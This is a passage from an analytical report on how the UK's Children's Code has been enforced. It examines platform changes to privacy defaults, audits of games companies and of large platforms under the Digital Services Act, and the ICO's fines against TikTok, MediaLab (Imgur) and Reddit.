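Location settings allow a rough test of this explanation, because the same fairly precise standard applies to every platform. By March 2025, BeReal, Sendit, Soda and X had all made changes. Snapchat and Instagram have maps that show users where their friends are, and these are much more central to the product, at least for Snapchat. In December 2025 the ICO was still discussing with Snap and Meta whether their maps complied, and the improvements came only in 2026, nearly five years after the code took full effect. The companies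 with more at stake took longer, though size may explain some of the delay, since Snap and Meta also have the resources to argue for longer.

The standard on profiling allows a second comparison, between targeted advertising and recommender systems. It covers both because both use a child's past behaviour to decide what to show next. Under its headline wording, platforms should turn profiling off by default for both, and protect children from harmful effects if it is on. The ICO insisted that platforms switch off profiling for advertising, but for recommenders it mainly asked whether they had appropriate protections. Platforms changed their advertising but not their recommenders.

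This comparison shows that a precise requirement isn't enough, since the requirement to keep profiling off by default has applied to recommenders since 2021. It also gives some support to those who favour rules, because the regulator got results where it treated the standard as a rule. But the two cases differ in other ways. The ICO found that many platforms showed children no adverts, or only adverts that did not depend on their personal data, and smaller companies often considered it too difficult to target adverts at children lawfully. The EU had also banned advertising to minors based on profiling. Platforms were giving up a practice that many of them had already abandoned, and few would give up profiling in their recommenders as readily.

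Wood found that YouTube and TikTok changed their recommenders in 2022 and 2023, apparently in response to laws that mostly impose broad duties to assess and reduce risk. These changes concerned which videos children saw, while the Children's Code covers only how platforms use children's data, so the two are not directly comparable. But the changes suggest that a broad duty can affect a valuable and complicated system when the law names that system and companies expect serious enforcement.

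Standards closer to principles also produced quick results in some cases. Under transparency, one of the code's vaguest standards, Dailymotion introduced a summary of its terms in simpler language and a reminder, shown before children upload a video, not to reveal personal information. Dailymotion said it had not thought of these changes until the ICO suggested them, and that a concrete suggestion saved it time. The ICO had in effect turned a principle into a specific instruction for one company. This is a good way to apply a vague standard when the fix is cheap, but the regulator has to talk to each company.

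The evidence suggests that companies change default settings sooner than they change systems that require judgement, but it does not establish that precise wording was the reason. The location and advertising cases suggest that visibility, commercial value and what the regulator asked for each matter at least as much as wording.

### Would the changes have happened anyway?

The staff who ran the programme were relatively confident that most of the changes were at least partly due to it. Those staff are not neutral, and the ICO's own economists wrote the review, but the economists were open about the limits of their evidence. They counted four changes to private profiles and four to advertising, but could not attribute one change in each group to the programme. They also noted that some platforms did not want to admit publicly that they had acted because of the regulator.

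Three platforms agreed to interviews, and their accounts show how hard it is to assign credit:

- Dailymotion would have introduced some protections without the ICO, but later and in a different form.
- X stopped showing adverts to under-18s and removed their option to share a precise location. It would have made the advertising change anyway to match its global policy, and could not say whether it would have changed location sharing.
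- Yubo, a French social app, stopped advertising to children, which the code does not require. The general expectation that companies should limit such advertising helped it to decide faster.

In all three cases the ICO seems to have affected the timing of changes more than their direction. Yubo and Dailymotion also said that contact from the regulator helped staff persuade colleagues that the work was a priority. This could matter in companies where someone already wants to make the change. We can infer less about companies where no one does, and those were probably less likely to agree to an interview.

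The ICO believes its programme led platforms to address problems it had not yet raised with them. When it wrote to platforms about one area, 13 of the 32 said they had also changed, or were planning to change, something in another. Some had acted because they knew about the programme or the forthcoming comparison table. But the Online Safety Act and the Digital Services Act were taking effect at the same time, and many of these companies operate in several countries. One platform told the ICO that it struggled to work out how the code's expectations differed from the Online Safety Act's. If a company can't tell the two apart when it tries to comply, researchers are unlikely to be able to separate their effects.

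### Services that stopped serving children

Some platforms responded by giving up their child users. The ICO had questions about the privacy settings of 12 platforms. Three already had good practice, four made the requested changes, two made some of them, and three ended up closed to British children. BeFriend and the photo-sharing service Flickr restricted themselves to adults, and the video app Triller became unavailable in the UK. Frog, another service, left the UK after the ICO raised questions about its location settings.

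The ICO's interim review does not treat departures as a bad outcome, because the ICO already had concerns about the platforms involved and can't tell whether its work caused them to leave. Yet the ICO's *Children's Code Strategy progress update* (2024) describes the aim as keeping children safe "within, rather than from, the digital world". By that measure, a 16-year-old who can no longer post photographs on Flickr has lost something, even if Flickr's previous settings were unsuitable for children. The ICO has not published an estimate of how many children lost access to a service, or where they went instead.

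An adults-only rule in the terms of service may also change very little. Children who keep using the platform with false dates of birth get the settings meant for adults, and the code may well still apply. BeFriend stopped encouraging users to turn on precise location sharing after the ICO intervened. Design tricks like this can defeat a protective default, and switching to adults-only terms would not have protected any children who remained on the platform.

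### Do the protections work?

Wood repeated his study for 2024 to 2026 with a wider range of services, including games and AI chatbots. The 5Rights Foundation's *Impact of regulation of children's digital lives* (2026) summarises the results, which cover 108 changes across 70 platforms. Only five platforms answered his requests for information. The main finding is that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved away from default protections. Their most common change was now to add a tool that someone has to switch on, especially parental controls.

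Wood regards this as a shift of responsibility from companies to children. Posos Devrani (2026), in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, goes further and argues that companies put their effort into whatever is easiest to document. She also mentions a more innocent explanation. A company can make teenagers' accounts private by default only once, and the four largest had done most of this work by 2024. The other platforms in the study, which probably had more left to do, were still mainly changing their defaults. The new pattern is therefore weak evidence that the largest companies became less willing to protect children, and better evidence that they are running out of cheap defaults to change and have not moved on to redesigning the more valuable parts of their products.

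The change still matters for children because a tool does nothing until a parent finds it and turns it on. Wood's first study had already found low use of parental controls and little sign that they worked well. The LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026) adds that there is little independently audited evidence on how well many of the newer tools work or how many families use them. In an ICO survey of more than 4,000 children and their parents, 41% of the children had tried to get round parental monitoring tools, according to MLex's *Over half of children would bypass age checks* (2026).

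*Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (September 2025) reports tests of the safety features in Instagram's Teen Accounts, which had launched a year earlier with private profiles, limits on messages and filters for sensitive content. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, and the academic research group Cybersecurity for Democracy published it with several child safety charities. The researchers set up test accounts and tried to reproduce the situations each feature was meant to handle. They judged that eight of the 47 features they tested worked fully, nine worked with limitations, and 30 were ineffective or no longer available. For example, blocks on searches about self-harm were easy to get round, but the mode that silences notifications at night worked.

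Meta rejected the findings. It said the report misrepresented its tools and how parents and teenagers use them, and that teenagers in the new accounts saw less sensitive content, received less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Outsiders can't check those claims. The researchers are not neutral either, since Béjar has campaigned against Meta and the charities want tougher laws. Their scoring also gives a minor feature the same weight as an important one. But they described their tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, which Meta has not done for its own claims.

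These successes and failures matter for the choice between rules and principles. Silencing notifications at night, a simple on-or-off function, worked, but blocking harmful searches, which has to handle misspellings, slang and new phrases, failed. Instagram's filter would have satisfied, on paper, a rule requiring a "self-harm search filter". A regulator would need to test regularly whether the filter reduced what teenagers could find, which is closer to enforcing a principle.

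Research on harmful content is also discouraging. Ofcom compared children's experiences before and after new duties under the Online Safety Act took effect in July 2025. Exposure to harmful content remained high, and children associated it most often with TikTok, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. Those duties are separate from the Children's Code, so the results don't measure whether the code works. But they suggest that what platforms recommend to children has remained a problem despite several years of changes to default settings.

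Neither the ICO nor the platforms have published what share of children still have a protective setting several months after joining a service. Dailymotion did not track how many children saw its new reminder, and X had received no feedback from users about its changes. The ICO plans to survey the same children and parents repeatedly to see how their experiences change. *More scrutiny for platforms under UK privacy watchdog's work to guard children* (Howse, 2026) reports that the ICO's findings on the programme's impact are due this winter.

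## What have audits found, and what could they not see?

The ICO staff who posed as children on social media platforms could see the screens but not the systems and decisions behind them. Auditors read a company's documents and question its staff. The ICO has audited games companies against the Children's Code in this way, and accounting firms audit the largest platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Academic researchers also use the word "audit" for experiments that record what an app does.

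### How the ICO audits a company

The ICO can audit a company with its consent under section 129 of the Data Protection Act, or compel it to take part by issuing an "assessment notice" under section 146. According to the ICO's guide to audits against the code, the regulator mostly relies on consent. It uses complaints, reported breaches, press stories and whistleblowers to find companies that pose a high risk to children, and it also considers companies that volunteer. It does not charge for the audit.

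The ICO and the company first agree on the scope. The guide lists 11 possible areas, including impact assessments, age assurance, profiling, nudge techniques and AI. The company then sends its policies, impact assessments, design documents and training material. The auditors read these, then spend three to five days interviewing staff, usually by video, on a schedule the company draws up with the auditors' input. They may watch staff at work on a shared screen, look at examples of how the company handles children's data and, where they think it appropriate, test whether a safeguard works.

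The company receives a draft report about two or three weeks later. It can accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation, and it sets out who will carry out the accepted ones and when. The ICO publishes a summary but keeps the detailed findings private. It warns that such a short inspection "cannot be deemed to be conclusive", and its audits rarely lead to enforcement.

Each report includes assurance ratings, which show how confident the auditors are that the company has suitable arrangements and follows them. A company can therefore earn a good rating without anyone measuring what happens to the children who use its products.

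Auditors word each recommendation with "must", "should" or "could". "Must" means that the law requires the company to act. "Should" means that the law does not strictly require the step, but the ICO expects it, and a company that does something else has to be able to show that its alternative complies. "Could" means that the step is optional. Because the code is not binding law, most recommendations based on its standards are likely to use "should".

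### What the ICO found at Gameforge

The ICO's *Gameforge 4D GmbH Age Appropriate Design Code Audit Report* (2023) covers a German company that publishes about 15 to 20 online PC games, mostly multiplayer role-playing games. Most are rated as suitable for children of 12 and under. The company attributed these ratings to the lack of adult content, but argued that younger children were unlikely to enjoy games that require complicated strategy and quick calculation.

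Gameforge gives all players a high level of protection instead of asking their age, as the code allows. It separates account data from players' identities, and does not profile players or track their location. The auditors examined 10 areas through documents and remote interviews, and rated the company's arrangements "reasonable", with "some scope for improvement".

The published recommendations mostly concern documents. Only one uses "must", and it requires Gameforge's privacy information to give enough detail about each use of data, its purpose and legal basis, and how long the company keeps the data. The UK GDPR lists these items, so this is one of the more rule-like parts of the law. In the other recommendations, the auditors said Gameforge "should" record whom it had consulted in its impact assessments, show that managers had approved them, and check that safeguards worked before starting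 to use the data. They also said it should write privacy information that children could understand and test it on users.

The auditors also recommended that Gameforge estimate the likely ages of its players and record the result, though they did not tell it to start collecting ages. It could use market research, anonymous statistics from streaming platforms or optional surveys inside the games. A company needs some idea of whether 9-year-olds play its games to know whether they need to be able to understand its privacy notice. But this means that even a company that protects everyone equally has to analyse its audience.

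The auditors also told Gameforge to document its approach to location and profiling, although it does not use either in a way that puts players at much risk. The documentation changes nothing for the children playing the games now, but it might stop a future manager from adding profiling without thinking about children, and it would help the company if the ICO ever opened an investigation.

Some of what the auditors learned would have been very hard to discover from outside. Gameforge uses each player's internet address to work out their country, then deletes the address after seven days and keeps only a scrambled version, which becomes impossible to reconstruct after another 180 days. At least one of two lawyers with data protection qualifications has to sign new contracts before a member of the management board does. An outsider could see that the game receives an internet address, but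 not when the company deletes it.

Some items on the auditors' list of good practice are less convincing. One is a feature of the game *Aion* that reminds players to take breaks and disconnects them after 24 hours of continuous play, by which time a child would have missed a night's sleep. The auditors published no view on whether this limit was suitable for children, even though the audit covered detrimental use of data.

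One rating is also weak evidence about the industry. The ICO tailors each audit to the company and says that the Gameforge report is not meant for comparison with its other reports. A "reasonable" rating would mean something quite different for a company that does not profile its players than for one whose business depends on profiling.

### What the ICO told other games companies

The ICO has also used audits to write general advice. Its *New guidance to industry issued for game developers on protecting children* (2023) drew on voluntary audits of developers, studios and publishers. The ICO's *Top tips for games designers* deals much more directly with game design than the published Gameforge recommendations do. For example, it suggests making players wait before they can go back and enter a different date of birth. It also advises designers to make purchase buttons neutral and to assess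 the risks of loot boxes, which are purchases with random contents.

The ICO is turning broad duties into a list of expected features, as Black's account of guidance predicts. But it does not always sort these features into "should" and "could" the way the code's wording suggests. High privacy by default is one of the code's most rule-like standards, yet the ICO lists turning voice chat off by default for children only as something a company "could" do.

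The tips also recommend that companies monitor players' clicks to find screens that unintentionally lead players to weaken their privacy settings. This may be the most useful recommendation, because it would produce evidence of whether children keep their protections. The ICO could ask for that evidence in every audit and publish totals without exposing any company's secrets.

### Companies that refuse, and companies that apply

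Gameforge had five lawyers with data protection qualifications and showed no third-party adverts, so an audit posed little risk to it. Several games companies praised their audits, and one called the process "smooth, open and collaborative". The ICO has had less success getting access where it most needed it. The two platforms that turned down voluntary audits during its supervision programme would have had to give the ICO access to their recommender systems. According to the ICO, both instead explained more about how the systems worked and how they governed them.

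A platform could refuse an audit without having something to hide. Recommender systems are valuable trade secrets, and there is a small risk that auditors will find a serious breach and report it to the enforcement team. But a company's own explanation is weaker evidence than an audit, since the company chooses what to explain. The ICO could have compelled an audit, but its firmer steps in that period were demands for information and new investigations, which suggests that it preferred to gather evidence for a possible penalty.

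Certification has a similar weakness. The ICO has approved a scheme run by the Age Check Certification Scheme (ACCS), which certifies online services against criteria based on the code. A certificate could help a school or parent choose between two apps, and it saves the regulator from doing the checking itself. But only five organisations held certificates by February 2023, although the code covers games, social media, streaming and online shops. Companies confident of passing are the most likely to apply, so we cannot judge from certificate holders how well other services treat children.

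### Testing what the software does

Regulators and researchers can avoid the problem of consent by testing services as ordinary users. In the largest such exercise, in November 2025, 27 data protection regulators examined 876 websites and apps used by children. Staff from the UK, Canadian and Guernsey regulators coordinated the work and wrote the report of their Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN, 2026). Testers spent around 30 minutes on each service, and GPEN (2026) stresses that the exercise was not a scientific study and did not find that anyone had broken the law.

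Only 56% of the services kept users' personal information private by default. Most services with a minimum age either did not check ages or relied on self-declaration. The testers could get round age checks in 72% of cases, sometimes by reinstalling the app or clearing cookies. However, that 72% represents 460 services, and the regulators counted only 397 with any form of age check, so the figure must include some services that had no check to get round.

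The testers also found discrepancies that an auditor who read only the privacy policies would have missed. The policies of 86 services aimed specifically at children stated that the company did not knowingly collect children's personal information, but 48 of these services required an email address. Some may have wanted a parent's address, but others were probably collecting the information their policies said they did not collect.

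Figueira, Markopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *DIFFAUDIT*, went further and recorded the data that services sent out. They created accounts for a child under 13, an adolescent of 13 to 15 and an adult on each of Roblox, Minecraft, TikTok, YouTube, Duolingo and Quizlet. They used every feature they could find on the app and the website, and captured the outgoing traffic before login, during account creation and after login. They then used GPT-4 to sort nearly 4,000 types of data into categories taken from US privacy laws, and compared the results between ages.

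All six services collected identifiers and personal information before the user logged in, when they could not yet know the user's age or have consent. All but one also sent such data to outside advertising and tracking companies before login. After login, the services treated young users' data much as they treated adults'. All but one handled data in ways their privacy policies did not disclose.

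These findings date from 2023 and concern US law, so they do not show breaches of the Children's Code. The researchers saw only what left the device, so they could not tell what a company did with the data afterwards, or whether an advertising company used it to target anyone. Finding no difference between ages is not always a bad sign. The same comparison would presumably find none at Gameforge, which protects everyone. It is a bad sign when children get the tracking of the loosest setting rather than the protection of the strictest, and the researchers' traffic records suggested that they did.

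Studies of children's apps on Android phones suggest that small developers have problems too. *On the conformance of Android applications with children's data protection regulations* (Lopes, Ta and Korkontzelos, 2023) found that a significant number of apps, including some designed for children, did not comply with safeguarding guidelines and the GDPR's rules on children's data. PocketGamer.biz's *Almost a quarter of children's games in the UK* reports a review of more than 400 children's apps on Google Play by Comparitech, a consumer group. Comparitech judged that almost 25% fell short of the Children's Code, mostly because they collected personal data without a clear section on children in their privacy policy. The review was partly a check of paperwork, and Comparitech's reading of the code has no legal weight. Google had labelled all of the failing apps "expert approved", which means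 that teachers and specialists thought the content enriching, but a parent could easily think the label meant the app was safe in other ways.

In *Children's online privacy in mobile games under spotlight* (2025), the ICO announced its own checks on 10 mobile games and gave its early view that many mobile games have especially intrusive design features. Three weeks later it refused a request to name the 10 games, according to its record of the request, *IC-457280-J7N8* (2025). By August 2026 it had obtained only the early commitments that MLex reported. By keeping the games anonymous, the ICO gives up some of the pressure that its table of named platforms put on social media companies. It may think it unfair to name companies before it has finished assessing them.

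Audits also need to test more than settings. Ofcom's *Behavioural audit of parental controls on gaming platforms* (2026) follows the steps a parent must take to find and use the controls on four platforms, and compares the design with good practice. This kind of walk-through can show that a control exists but few parents would find it, which a policy document or a recording of network traffic would not reveal.

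### Audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year and publish the report. This removes the problem the ICO had with companies refusing audits, but it creates another, because the auditor is paid by the company it is judging.

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audit reports, published in 2024, on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The accounting firm EY audited the first three platforms and KPMG audited TikTok. One provision the auditors had to check bans adverts based on profiling where a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor.

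In its audit of Meta, EY took "reasonable certainty" about a user's age to mean the age that the user had stated. Meta showed no adverts to users it identified as minors, so it passed. The test could not detect a 12-year-old who had claimed to be 20 and was seeing adverts chosen by profiling. EY's reading has some basis in the law, since the act does not oblige platforms to collect extra personal data to find out who is a minor. But in the UK, the ICO told platforms in its *Open letter issued to tech firms to strengthen age checks* (2026) that modern technology left them with no excuse for ineffective checks, and asked Facebook and Instagram, among others, to show that theirs met its expectations. An age check that satisfied an EU auditor could therefore still concern the UK regulator.

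EY reported that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" that YouTube sorted minors from adults properly, using various sources of data. It did not describe the method or give an error rate. EY therefore applied two different tests to the same phrase in the same year, and published too little about the more demanding one for anyone to check it.

KPMG gave no opinion on TikTok's general duty to protect minors because the European Commission had already opened proceedings against the company. KPMG was also the most candid auditor about recommender systems. Platforms have to let users change how these systems choose content, and KPMG said it could not get enough evidence that TikTok's options had worked properly throughout the period. EY was satisfied with Facebook and Instagram once it had confirmed that users could easily find and change the option, and its reports on the two platforms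 were almost identical. At YouTube, EY compared recommendations before and after a change but did not publish how much they differed.

Solarova and colleagues conclude that auditors who admitted the limits of their evidence gave worse verdicts, while unsupported claims led to good ones. This fairly describes four reports, but the pattern is weak because it rests on a single candid auditor, and refusing to give an opinion is not a finding of failure. The researchers could read only the public versions, so EY may have done more than it published. They also favour a rival method that they work on themselves, in which auditors simulate users and record how the software responds. Their argument for it is still strong, because platforms change their recommenders constantly, and a check on one day is weak evidence of how they will behave the next month. Platforms' own explanations can also be wrong.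 Earlier research that they cite found that TikTok had explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain accounts with the words "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything.

### How a vague duty shapes the test

When the law does not specify what to check, the auditor has to choose, and that choice largely determines what the audit can find.

| Requirement | What the auditor or tester checked | What remained unknown |
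|---|---|---|
| Children's Code standards at Gameforge | Policies, impact assessments and staff accounts | How the games affect children |
| Meta's duty not to profile known minors for adverts | The age users stated | How many had lied |
| The same duty at YouTube | Whether the platform sorted users by age with "reasonable accuracy" | How often it was wrong |
| US limits on using the data of under-13s and under-16s, in the study by Figueira and colleagues | Data leaving the device | What companies did with it |
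| Private settings by default, in the sweep by GPEN | The settings a tester saw | Whether children kept them |

Auditors cannot directly observe "the best interests of the child", so the ICO checks whether the company considered them and kept a record. Written reasoning lets a regulator see whether the company noticed an obvious risk. But this approach rewards companies for documenting their decisions well, so a carefully recorded bad decision can look better than an unrecorded good one.

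Precise wording makes outside testing easier. Figueira and colleagues could build an experiment around ages 13 and 16 because US law names those ages. But a single vague condition can make an otherwise precise rule harder to audit. The EU's ban on profiled adverts to minors is precise except for the phrase "reasonable certainty", and that phrase determined what EY tested at Meta.

Lawmakers could keep the duty broad and have the regulator specify the test. The European Commission, for example, could require auditors to open accounts with false ages, report how many the platform detected and publish the method. Auditors could then use these figures to compare how well platforms' age checks work. But platforms would start to design for the test, perhaps by learning to recognise the auditors' accounts, so the regulator would have to keep changing it. This would take technical staff and regular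 access to the platforms, which the ICO did not get from the two companies that turned it down.

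## How have breaches been punished?

The ICO's fines have come from investigations separate from its audits. By the summer of 2026 it had fined three companies over children's use of their services: TikTok in 2023, and in February 2026 both Reddit and MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur. In each case children under 13 had used the service without a parent's consent.

| | TikTok | MediaLab (Imgur) | Reddit |
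|---|---|---|---|
| Period of the breaches | May 2018 to July 2020 | September 2021 to September 2025 | May 2018 to July 2025 |
| Articles of the UK GDPR | 5(1)(a), 8, 12, 13 | 5(1)(a), 6, 8, 35 | 5(1)(a), 6, 8, 35 |
| Fine the ICO first proposed | £27 million | £393,000 | £17.6 million |
| Fine it imposed | £12.7 million | £247,590 | £14,472,500 |
| Status | Under appeal, main arguments not yet heard | No appeal reported | Under appeal |

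Article 5(1)(a) requires companies to process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Article 6 lists the grounds that make processing lawful, including consent. Article 8 lets an online service rely on a child's own consent only from the age of 13. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise consent, and the company must make "reasonable efforts" to check that they have. Articles 12 and 13 cover the information companies give users, and Article 35 requires impact assessments.

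### TikTok

TikTok asked new users for their date of birth and turned away anyone who gave an age under 13, but it accepts that younger children got in by giving a false date. The ICO estimated that up to 1.4 million UK children under 13 used the app in 2020. It concluded that TikTok had used their data without parental consent and had not explained clearly enough how it used people's data. After TikTok responded to the proposed fine, the ICO dropped a provisional finding about especially sensitive data and more than halved the fine.

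The fine was for breaches that ended on 28 July 2020, five weeks before the Children's Code came into force, though the fine is often listed with the Children's Code cases.

TikTok appealed, and the tribunals have so far dealt only with an argument about free expression. Under the Data Protection Act, the ICO needs a court's permission before it can fine anyone over the use of personal data for journalistic, academic, artistic or literary purposes. TikTok argued that the fine was void because its platform carries people's creative videos, so it used data for artistic purposes. If TikTok were right, the ICO would probably need a court's permission to fine any video platform on similar facts, and would have to show reason to suspect a failure of substantial public importance.

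The First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against the ICO, rejected the argument in June 2025. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, called the decision "a win for the public" in a statement from the ICO (2025). TikTok appealed again, and three Upper Tribunal judges dismissed that appeal in *TikTok -v- Information Commissioner* (2026). They held that the processing itself must have an artistic purpose, and that helping artistic material to reach an audience is not enough.

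The judges then sent the rest of the case back to the First-tier Tribunal. Monckton Chambers' *Information Commissioner secures significant victory against TikTok* (2026) reported the ruling in August, three years and four months after the fine. No tribunal had yet considered whether TikTok broke the law, and a child who was 12 when the breaches ended is now an adult. The Upper Tribunal commented on the delay and advised the lower tribunal to be cautious about splitting cases in this way.

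### MediaLab

MediaLab, a Californian company that buys and runs online brands, acquired Imgur on 27 September 2021, less than four weeks after the Children's Code took full effect. Imgur's terms said the site was not meant for children under 13, but asked parents to supervise any younger children who used it. According to the ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026), the company did nothing to enforce either condition, as it never asked users their age and had no way to tell whether a parent was present. When the ICO asked, the company said it had removed no underage accounts in the previous 12 months.

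MediaLab could not tell the ICO how many children used Imgur, and had to correct its first figure for UK users of all ages. The ICO set the company's figures aside and used Ofcom's surveys of children's media use and official population statistics to estimate that Imgur had between 46,000 and 96,000 UK users under 13 a year from 2021 to 2023. The finding of a breach does not depend on an exact number, but the ICO used the estimates to judge how serious the breach was.

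The company told the ICO that it relied on consent, and sent a picture of the pop-up shown at registration. Nothing in the pop-up involved a parent. Most of the children using Imgur had no account, so a request made at registration would have missed them.

MediaLab also thought at first that it did not need an impact assessment because of the type of information it collected. The ICO lists offering online services directly to children as high-risk processing, and it counts a service open to everyone as offered directly to children. In May 2025 MediaLab said it was preparing an assessment, but it abandoned it in August. The assessment it eventually supplied was about its decision to block UK users. In October 2025 it accepted that it had lacked a lawful basis for using younger children's data and should have carried out an assessment.

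The notice shows how the ICO arrived at its figure. It rated both breaches as of medium seriousness and started from 15% of the legal maximum for each, then multiplied by 7% to allow for the company's size:

- For processing without a lawful basis, £17.5 million × 15% × 7% = £183,750.
- For the missing assessment, £8.7 million × 15% × 7% = £91,350.

It then took 10% off the total of £275,100. Using 10% for size instead of 7% would have made that total £393,000, the fine it first proposed, so the lower turnover that MediaLab reported during the case probably accounts for most of the drop from the proposed fine.

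### Why leaving the UK did not end the case

In August 2025 MediaLab told the ICO that it would withdraw Imgur from the UK by February 2026 because of "market conditions", and a week later it brought the date forward to 30 September. It stopped looking into age checks for the UK, citing their cost and the timing of its exit. The ICO formally notified MediaLab of its proposed fine on 10 September. From 30 September people in the UK could not log in to Imgur or view its images, including those embedded in other websites.

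The Data Protection Act allows the ICO to fine a company that "has failed, or is failing" to comply, so a breach that has stopped can still lead to a penalty. The breach ended when MediaLab blocked UK users from its site, but the block did nothing for children who had already used the site, and the ICO refused to treat it as reducing the harm. MediaLab also remained responsible for the UK data it still held. The ICO also wanted to deter other companies, and MediaLab if it reopened the site.

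MediaLab's withdrawal from the UK contributed to the 10% reduction (£27,510) in its fine, along with its admissions and its promise to carry out a child-focused assessment and introduce age checks before any return. If withdrawal had cancelled the fine, any company under investigation could have escaped it by closing to British users, and a service with few of them would have had a strong reason to do so. The ICO's approach removes that incentive, but it does not restore the service for the 13- to 17-year-olds who were allowed to use it.

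MediaLab had 28 days to appeal. RPC's *Reddit fined £14.47m by ICO for unlawful processing of children's data* (2026), written in June, covers both 2026 cases but mentions an appeal only by Reddit.

### Reddit

Reddit's terms banned children under 13, but it did nothing to enforce the ban until July 2025. It asked users to declare that they were over 18 before showing them content marked as adult, but didn't check their answers. *ICO's age assurance expectations and the £14.5m Reddit fine*, a commentary by Leiu from the law firm Burges Salmon, reports that the ICO estimated 537,000 UK children used Reddit in 2024. About 226,000 of them, or roughly two in five, were under 13.

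Reddit argued that these children made up only about 1% of its users, that it had not designed the platform to appeal to children, and that checking everyone's age would be disproportionate. This concern is reasonable because age checks affect the privacy of the other 99%. The ICO answered that the number of children was substantial, whatever the percentage. On that view, the larger a platform becomes, the less it can rely on children being a small share of its users.

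Reddit did not get parents' consent either, so it put forward two other legal grounds. It first argued that it needed the data to perform its contract with its users. The ICO rejected this because Reddit did not offer its service to under-13s, so there was no offer they could accept. Reddit also claimed a legitimate interest in using the data, a ground that involves balancing the company's interest against the rights of the people affected. The ICO decided that the children's rights outweighed Reddit's interest. *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement*, by the law firm Reed Smith, points out that the ICO's notice in the earlier TikTok case did not address legitimate interests. Companies therefore learned the ICO's position nearly three years after the first fine, and Reddit's appeal may overturn it.

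Banning children can therefore leave a platform worse off, because the ban rules out a contract with them, makes it hard to argue that the platform needs their data, and has to be enforced. MediaLab, which let younger children in on a condition it never applied, committed the same breach.

The second finding was that Reddit had not assessed risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to use the platform. According to *An analysis of the ICO's Reddit decision and Ofcom's comparable powers*, by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the ICO also found Reddit's privacy notice incomplete and unclear. The ICO's summary of the decision in *Reddit, Inc* (2026) includes only the lack of a lawful basis and the missing assessment.

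The ICO reduced its proposed fine after Reddit's reply led it to revise parts of its assessment, according to MLex's *Reddit's £14.5m UK privacy fine was cut by almost a fifth* (2026). The final fine is still about £64 for each child under 13 on the platform in 2024. The same calculation for Imgur, using the ICO's 2023 estimate, gives less than £3. Reddit's breach lasted longer, but most of the difference is probably due to turnover, which the ICO has to consider if a fine is to deter a large company.

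Reddit began age checks for adult content in July 2025 and started asking new account holders for their age. The ICO gave Reddit no credit for these changes. It said in *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) that it was keeping the new system, which relies mainly on self-declaration, under review. Reddit had appealed by 1 April 2026.

The ICO cannot recover a fine while it is under appeal. The two fines under appeal make up about 99% of the £27.4 million it has imposed in the three cases.

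### Which duties did the work?

The three UK cases fit the prediction that penalties would rest mostly on easily proved facts and not on children's best interests alone. Every provision applied in them comes from data protection law that took effect in 2018, before the code existed, and the ICO did not find any company in breach of the code's standards themselves.

The code still mattered in the MediaLab case, mostly in deciding whom to investigate and how seriously to treat what the ICO found:

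| Stage of the case | What the ICO used from the code |
|---|---|
| Choosing companies | A 2021 risk assessment of services that might not conform to the code |
| First letter to MediaLab | Concerns about standards 1 (best interests) and 3 (age appropriate application) |
| Finding on impact assessments | Standard 2, to help show that a service not aimed at children still needs an assessment |
| Seriousness of the breach | Standard 1, in support of a high level of protection for children's data |

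The ICO could probably have reached both findings without the code, since it also relied on its list of high-risk processing and its general guidance. It used "best interests" when deciding how serious the breach was. It also considered the content on the site, which legally made a breach about consent and paperwork more serious. In April and July 2025, ICO staff found sexual images and scenes of serious violence on Imgur, even with the setting for mature content switched off. MediaLab pointed to its automatic filters and human moderators. The ICO replied that these had not kept harmful content from children, and that MediaLab had not introduced them to protect under-13s in particular.

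However, the law only partly defined the duties in these cases. Article 8 sets a fixed age of 13, but its requirement of "reasonable efforts" to check for parental consent is open to interpretation. Article 35 requires an assessment where a high risk is likely, but leaves room to argue about how thorough it has to be. MediaLab made no effort to involve parents and did no assessment, so the ICO never had to decide how much would have been enough. Reddit's defence raised harder questions about proportionality and competing interests, which a tribunal can most easily answer differently from the ICO.

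A case against a company with a poor age check and a thin assessment would therefore be a much better test of the unsettled parts of the law. The ICO's review of Reddit's new age checks could become such a test. The lack of a "best interests" fine doesn't prove that the principle is unenforceable, since investigators with several possible charges tend to pick the easiest to prove.

### Four years and five months

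The Children's Code took full effect on 2 September 2021. The ICO fined MediaLab on 4 February 2026, four years and five months later. This was its first fine for conduct after the Code took full effect.

Nearly three years, about two thirds of this time, passed between the deadline and the ICO's first letter to MediaLab on 21 August 2024. The case itself took a little over 17 months. The ICO had already rated social media and messaging as high-risk in its May 2021 risk assessment, and had noticed that Imgur ranked eleventh among the sites and apps where UK children watched videos. Addleshaw Goddard traces the Reddit investigation back to the same assessment. In the meantime, some companies were waiting to see whether the ICO would enforce the code. It sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice over a chatbot in 2023, but that case ended without a penalty.

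The ICO's investigation into TikTok's recommender system, opened in March 2025, shows how a case can also stall after it starts. *ICO launches investigation into how social platforms use children's personal data*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the ICO expected the investigation to shed more light on how these systems work. TikTok appealed against the ICO's information notice, a binding demand for information.

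Under the Data Protection Act, a company that appeals against an information notice normally does not have to supply the information until the appeal is over. The ICO can demand it sooner in urgent cases if it justifies the urgency. The rule protects companies from handing over trade secrets in response to an unlawful demand. But while an appeal against a fine only postpones payment, an appeal against an information notice leaves the regulator without the evidence it needs to decide whether there was a breach. This matters most for systems such as recommenders, which a regulator can't judge by looking at what appears on screen.

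### Ireland's fines over public accounts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission supervises many of the largest platforms for the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It has imposed much larger fines than the ICO, for the kind of default settings that the UK code covers.

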